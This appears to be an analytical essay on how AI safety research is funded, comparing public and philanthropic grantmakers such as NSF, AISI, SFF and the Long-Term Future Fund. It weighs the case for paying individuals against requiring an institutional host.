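Only the Long-Term Future Fund mostly paid individuals. The report *July 2021*, by fund managers Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists 18 grantees and about $982,000 in grants. The table covers 16 of them, who account for 91% of the money. Thirteen of the 16 were named people or small teams, although one later declined the grant. The fund's records are incomplete because it made public reports optional that year. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

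At least eight of those 13 grants involved someone who was studying or working at a university, or about to start. For example, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov received $85,530 for research during his PhD at Cambridge. If a public agency had funded him through his university, he would have appeared in the first column. The table therefore shows who received the money, which can differ from where the research took place.

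The same donor can also support different kinds of recipients through different funds. Jaan Tallinn's money supported individuals through the Long-Term Future Fund, which received $675,000 from him through SFF in 2021, while in SFF's own 2025 round his money went almost entirely to organisations.

### How many people work in the field

Headcounts might show whether these differences have affected the whole field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, counting two half-time staff as one person. The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

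The analysis lists organisations and estimates their staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Its technical list has 67 active organisations with about nine staff each. It groups staff by research topic but not by type of employer, so it cannot show what share work at universities.

Headcounts that start from organisations are likely to miss professors who spend one day a week on safety and independent researchers. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* suggests that the number of academics working on safety may have grown faster than the number of people at new organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the field. If so, these headcounts may miss some of the fastest growth.

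The total is also uncertain. A commenter noticed that the author's revised figures for past years were consistently higher than the originals, and suggested that the true number today could be 50–100% higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The author replied that the new analysis included more organisations and used a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always been its current size. These changes explain some of the revisions to past years but do not rule out an undercount today.

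The 2026 figures for individual types of employer are even rougher. In March, Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. AISI says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, though not all of them work on alignment. These sources define safety work differently, so their figures can't be combined to give a reliable share for companies, government or universities.

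Governments can also bring people into the field by hiring them, as AISI does. An independent researcher who has no host for an AISI grant can still apply for a job there.

A large grant programme could still have a noticeable effect. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 projects employed two people full-time, that would be 120 people, a fifth of the 2025 estimate for people working in technical AI safety. It is unclear how many would be new to the field, since some would be professors and students who already worked on safety.

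### Other explanations for the pattern

Eligibility rules explain some of the zeros in the table of awards. No company could win a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems award, and the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees could not have applied for one in their own names. But the table does not establish that the rules are why public money goes to universities and philanthropic money goes elsewhere.

Eligibility doesn't explain why universities received so little from SFF, which accepts applications from them, or why they won 17 of 20 Systemic Safety Grants when competing with businesses and non-profits.

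SFF's 2025 round is an unusually good test of evaluators' preferences because its three groups of evaluators, the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, had the same eligibility rules and most of the same applications. All three could recommend money for any application that had already received a Speculation Grant.

| Track | Total recommended | Share to universities | Share to named researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
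| Main | $14.97 million | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Freedom | $13.99 million | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Fairness | $1.8 million | 19% | 0% |

The Fairness evaluators gave universities about 60 times as large a share of their money as the other two groups did. This is strong evidence that evaluators' preferences can greatly change the mix of recipients under identical rules. But the Fairness track was small, and two university groups account for most of its university share. Applicants could also flag their work for a particular track, which may have influenced how closely each group of evaluators read it.

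The funders also paid for different kinds of work. NSF wanted research on learning systems, while SFF also recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $783,000 for a centre that supports journalism about AI. Few university laboratories would propose work of either kind. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that 86% of the money in the round went to AI, so a fair comparison would leave out the other 14% and the AI projects that were not research.

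Who wins grants also depends on who applies. If universities sent 85% of the applications for the Systemic Safety Grants, they would have won 17 of the 20 grants with the same success rate as everyone else. AISI has not published the share of applications that came from universities. SFF does not publish its unsuccessful applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether universities rarely apply to SFF or are often rejected.

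Salaries affect who applies. A professor already has a salary, and NSF normally covers no more than two months of it a year, so most of a grant can go to students and equipment. An independent researcher needs the grant to live on. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said in 2023 that they often offered about 70% of what a grantee could earn in industry. A good engineer might therefore choose a job at an AI company even if every funder accepted individuals.

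A fund's budget can affect who gets grants as much as its eligibility rules do. At the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund had less money available, so it raised its standards. Individuals were as eligible as before but less likely to receive a grant. The fund's managers estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard.

Many philanthropic grants go to universities anyway. Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research on interpreting language models at Northeastern University. That is almost as much as SFF recommended for all universities in 2025. Schmidt Sciences (2025) had awarded more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects by July 2025, and it mostly funds established researchers. It described the Alignment Project as offering grants to academic researchers, although AISI also accepted non-profits.

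The best way to isolate the effect of an eligibility rule would be to change it while keeping the funder, topic and budget the same. AISI came closest to this when it broadened eligibility between the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. But it also brought in new funders and made much larger grants, so a change in who received grants could have several causes.

### Concentration in other fields of science

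Other fields of science have better data on public and philanthropic grants. If philanthropists in those fields spread their money more widely than governments do, that would support the idea that philanthropy's looser rules help outsiders.

*Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024) used US tax records to identify nearly a million grants to universities and research institutions. It found that philanthropists tended to fund institutions near them and to keep funding the same ones. Local giving could help a lesser-known university with a wealthy donor nearby, but repeated grants to the same recipients make it harder for a newcomer to get a first grant.

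*Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020) examined nearly 20,000 competitive grants from 15 major public and private Danish funders and found that a small group of researchers received a large share of the money. One likely reason was that the funders had similar priorities and did not coordinate, so the same people could win grants from several of them. An additional funder does little for outsiders if it favors the same applicants as the others.

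Philanthropic funders can also be highly selective by design. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives a few hundred biomedical scientists long-term support and considerable freedom. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found that the institute's scientists produced more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. This is good evidence for flexible, long-term funding, but the institute's scientists already had excellent records and posts at research institutions.

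These studies give little reason to expect philanthropic money to be less concentrated in general. They mostly cover researchers already at institutions, so they provide little evidence about funds that pay individuals directly.

SFF's money was fairly concentrated. The ten largest of its 88 recommendations made up 38% of the total, while the median recommendation was about $240,000. A philanthropic funder could limit this concentration without changing who is eligible by capping each award, as NSF did in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.

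### What happened to people funded as individuals

A grant to an individual could affect the field long after it ends if it helps that person start a career. In 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Nick Hay $150,000 to build environments for testing AI alignment as a visiting scholar at Berkeley. The next year, he co-founded a company, Encultured AI, with one of his advisers. Rob Long, who received one of Manifund's small grants in 2023, now leads Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the welfare of AI systems. He had already worked at Oxford, so he was not new to research.

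Others have stayed independent. The Long-Term Future Fund supported John Wentworth's research in 2021, and SFF recommended $258,000 for it in 2025 through Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that receives his grants. Some researchers evidently prefer to work independently for years, so a funder that judges grants by how many recipients find employers would undervalue these researchers.

Results can also be slow or disappointing. Bergal and colleagues describe a third grant to Joe Collman, who had found a new problem with AI safety via debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. The manager who evaluated the grant valued this work but worried that Collman had produced so little. In another case, the fund paid someone to work with an Oxford doctoral student. The two stopped working together, and the fund gave $28,320 to a replacement.

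Examples like these cannot show what people would have done without the money. Dan Hendrycks, who declined a 2021 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, co-founded the Center for AI Safety the following year. That grant was for an unrelated competition, so the comparison is weak, but it shows that a talented person may succeed without a particular grant.

The largest set of career data comes from MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers and pays them a stipend. In a 2024 survey of its early participants, 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, either for an employer or independently. However, fewer than half of those surveyed replied, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. MATS also selects its participants and gives them mentors, so someone who receives only money might do less well.

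In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they had no public data on the later careers of people they had paid to learn new skills, but were working on an evaluation. Comparing people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one would be especially useful, since the two groups should be otherwise similar.

Studies in other fields have compared people who narrowly won grants with people who narrowly missed them. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined early-career grants in the Netherlands. Over the next eight years, narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as people who had narrowly missed out, partly because those who missed out then applied for fewer grants. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that narrowly missing an NIH grant made junior scientists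 more likely to drop out of the NIH system, but those who stayed went on to do better than the narrow winners.

An early grant can therefore have lasting effects, so an early exclusion plausibly can too. But these scientists were all eligible to apply and had institutional support. A software engineer who cannot apply might react differently from a biologist whose application failed.

### The case for requiring an institution

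Requiring applicants to be affiliated with an institution makes recipients easier to hold to account, and may also make research careers more stable. A university can often keep paying a professor when a grant ends, and can help a student find another supervisor. An independent researcher may have to leave the field after one rejected grant application.

The strongest objection is that this stability comes from the university, and public funders can be as unpredictable as donors. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme accepted proposals for only two years. AISI announced a second round of the Alignment Project, then dropped it. According to Brooks, CIFAR's four Alignment Project awards are for only one year, with a possible second. Philanthropic funds are no more reliable. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its standard while it tried to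 raise money, and it has since closed. A researcher with a permanent university post could keep their job through all of these changes.

Universities also train students. A grant to a professor can pay for PhD students who learn research methods, publish papers and later supervise students of their own. This may increase the number of researchers more than giving the same amount to a researcher who works alone.

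Philanthropists can pay for graduate training directly. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 round supported Krasheninnikov's PhD, a master's degree at Cambridge and a part-time PhD in Maryland. Students with their own funding depend less on whether a professor has a grant in the right area. Universities still have to admit and teach them, which is a reason to support universities but not a reason to refuse to pay individuals.

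The third argument is that public funders can reach people whom donors do not know. NSF publishes its calls and uses outside reviewers, so a professor in Nebraska can apply without knowing anyone in AI safety. AISI invited people only beginning to explore alignment, and the Alignment Project's winners include physicists, statisticians and economists. Many of them had little reason to know the donors who fund most AI safety organisations.

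Donors rely more on people who already know the field. Two of the 12 evaluators in SFF's 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which SFF recommended $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of this came from their track, so the figures are not evidence that they favoured their own organisation. But an applicant with no links to this community has to convince people who know many of the other applicants personally.

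Who works in AI safety may depend more on whether funders hold open calls than on whether their money is public. The AI Safety Fund distributed private money through requests for proposals, and one of its grants went to Morgan State University, a historically Black university in Baltimore that is not known as a centre of AI safety research. Academic reviewers also have their own networks. A little-known professor may find NSF more open than SFF, but someone without an employer cannot apply to NSF.

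### The case for paying individuals and new groups

AI changes quickly, so a project may be out of date before it starts if funding takes a year. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, although some applicants waited months. NSF's reviews can take six months.

Philanthropic funding can also be slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its main rounds take about six to eight months from launch to recommendations, although its Speculation Grants usually take a few weeks to a month. AISI's ten-week target for the Challenge Fund was much shorter than SFF's main rounds. Speed depends more on the size of the award and the review process than on whether the money is public.

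Flexible rules also make it easier to start organisations. In 2021, the Centre for the Governance of AI was leaving the University of Oxford to become an independent non-profit because its director had taken a job at DeepMind. The Long-Term Future Fund provided $177,000 towards its legal costs and first salaries. Some public programmes would not have covered those legal costs. By 2025, the centre was well enough established for SFF to recommend $756,000, most of it dependent on matching donations.

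A new organisation does not always add people to the field. The centre already existed at Oxford, and the grant paid one of its staff to set up the non-profit. The fund manager who approved the grant worried that leaving the university could make it harder to recruit people who valued academic prestige. Each new organisation also needs its own payroll and accounts.

Paying individuals could also bring in people without research credentials, such as experienced software engineers. Employers and universities often use degrees to choose between applicants, so they will overlook some people who could do excellent research. A $30,000 grant lets a funder find out at a modest cost whether someone without those credentials can do the work.

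Credentials still matter later in a career, and some grantees used money paid to them personally to qualify for jobs they might not otherwise have got. The master's student at Cambridge was a software engineer who had already received an Open Philanthropy grant to study AI on his own. The part-time PhD student worked at a Johns Hopkins laboratory, where he needed a doctorate to lead an AI safety project. The manager who approved his grant called it "quite marginal" but wanted someone who knew about AI safety in that position.
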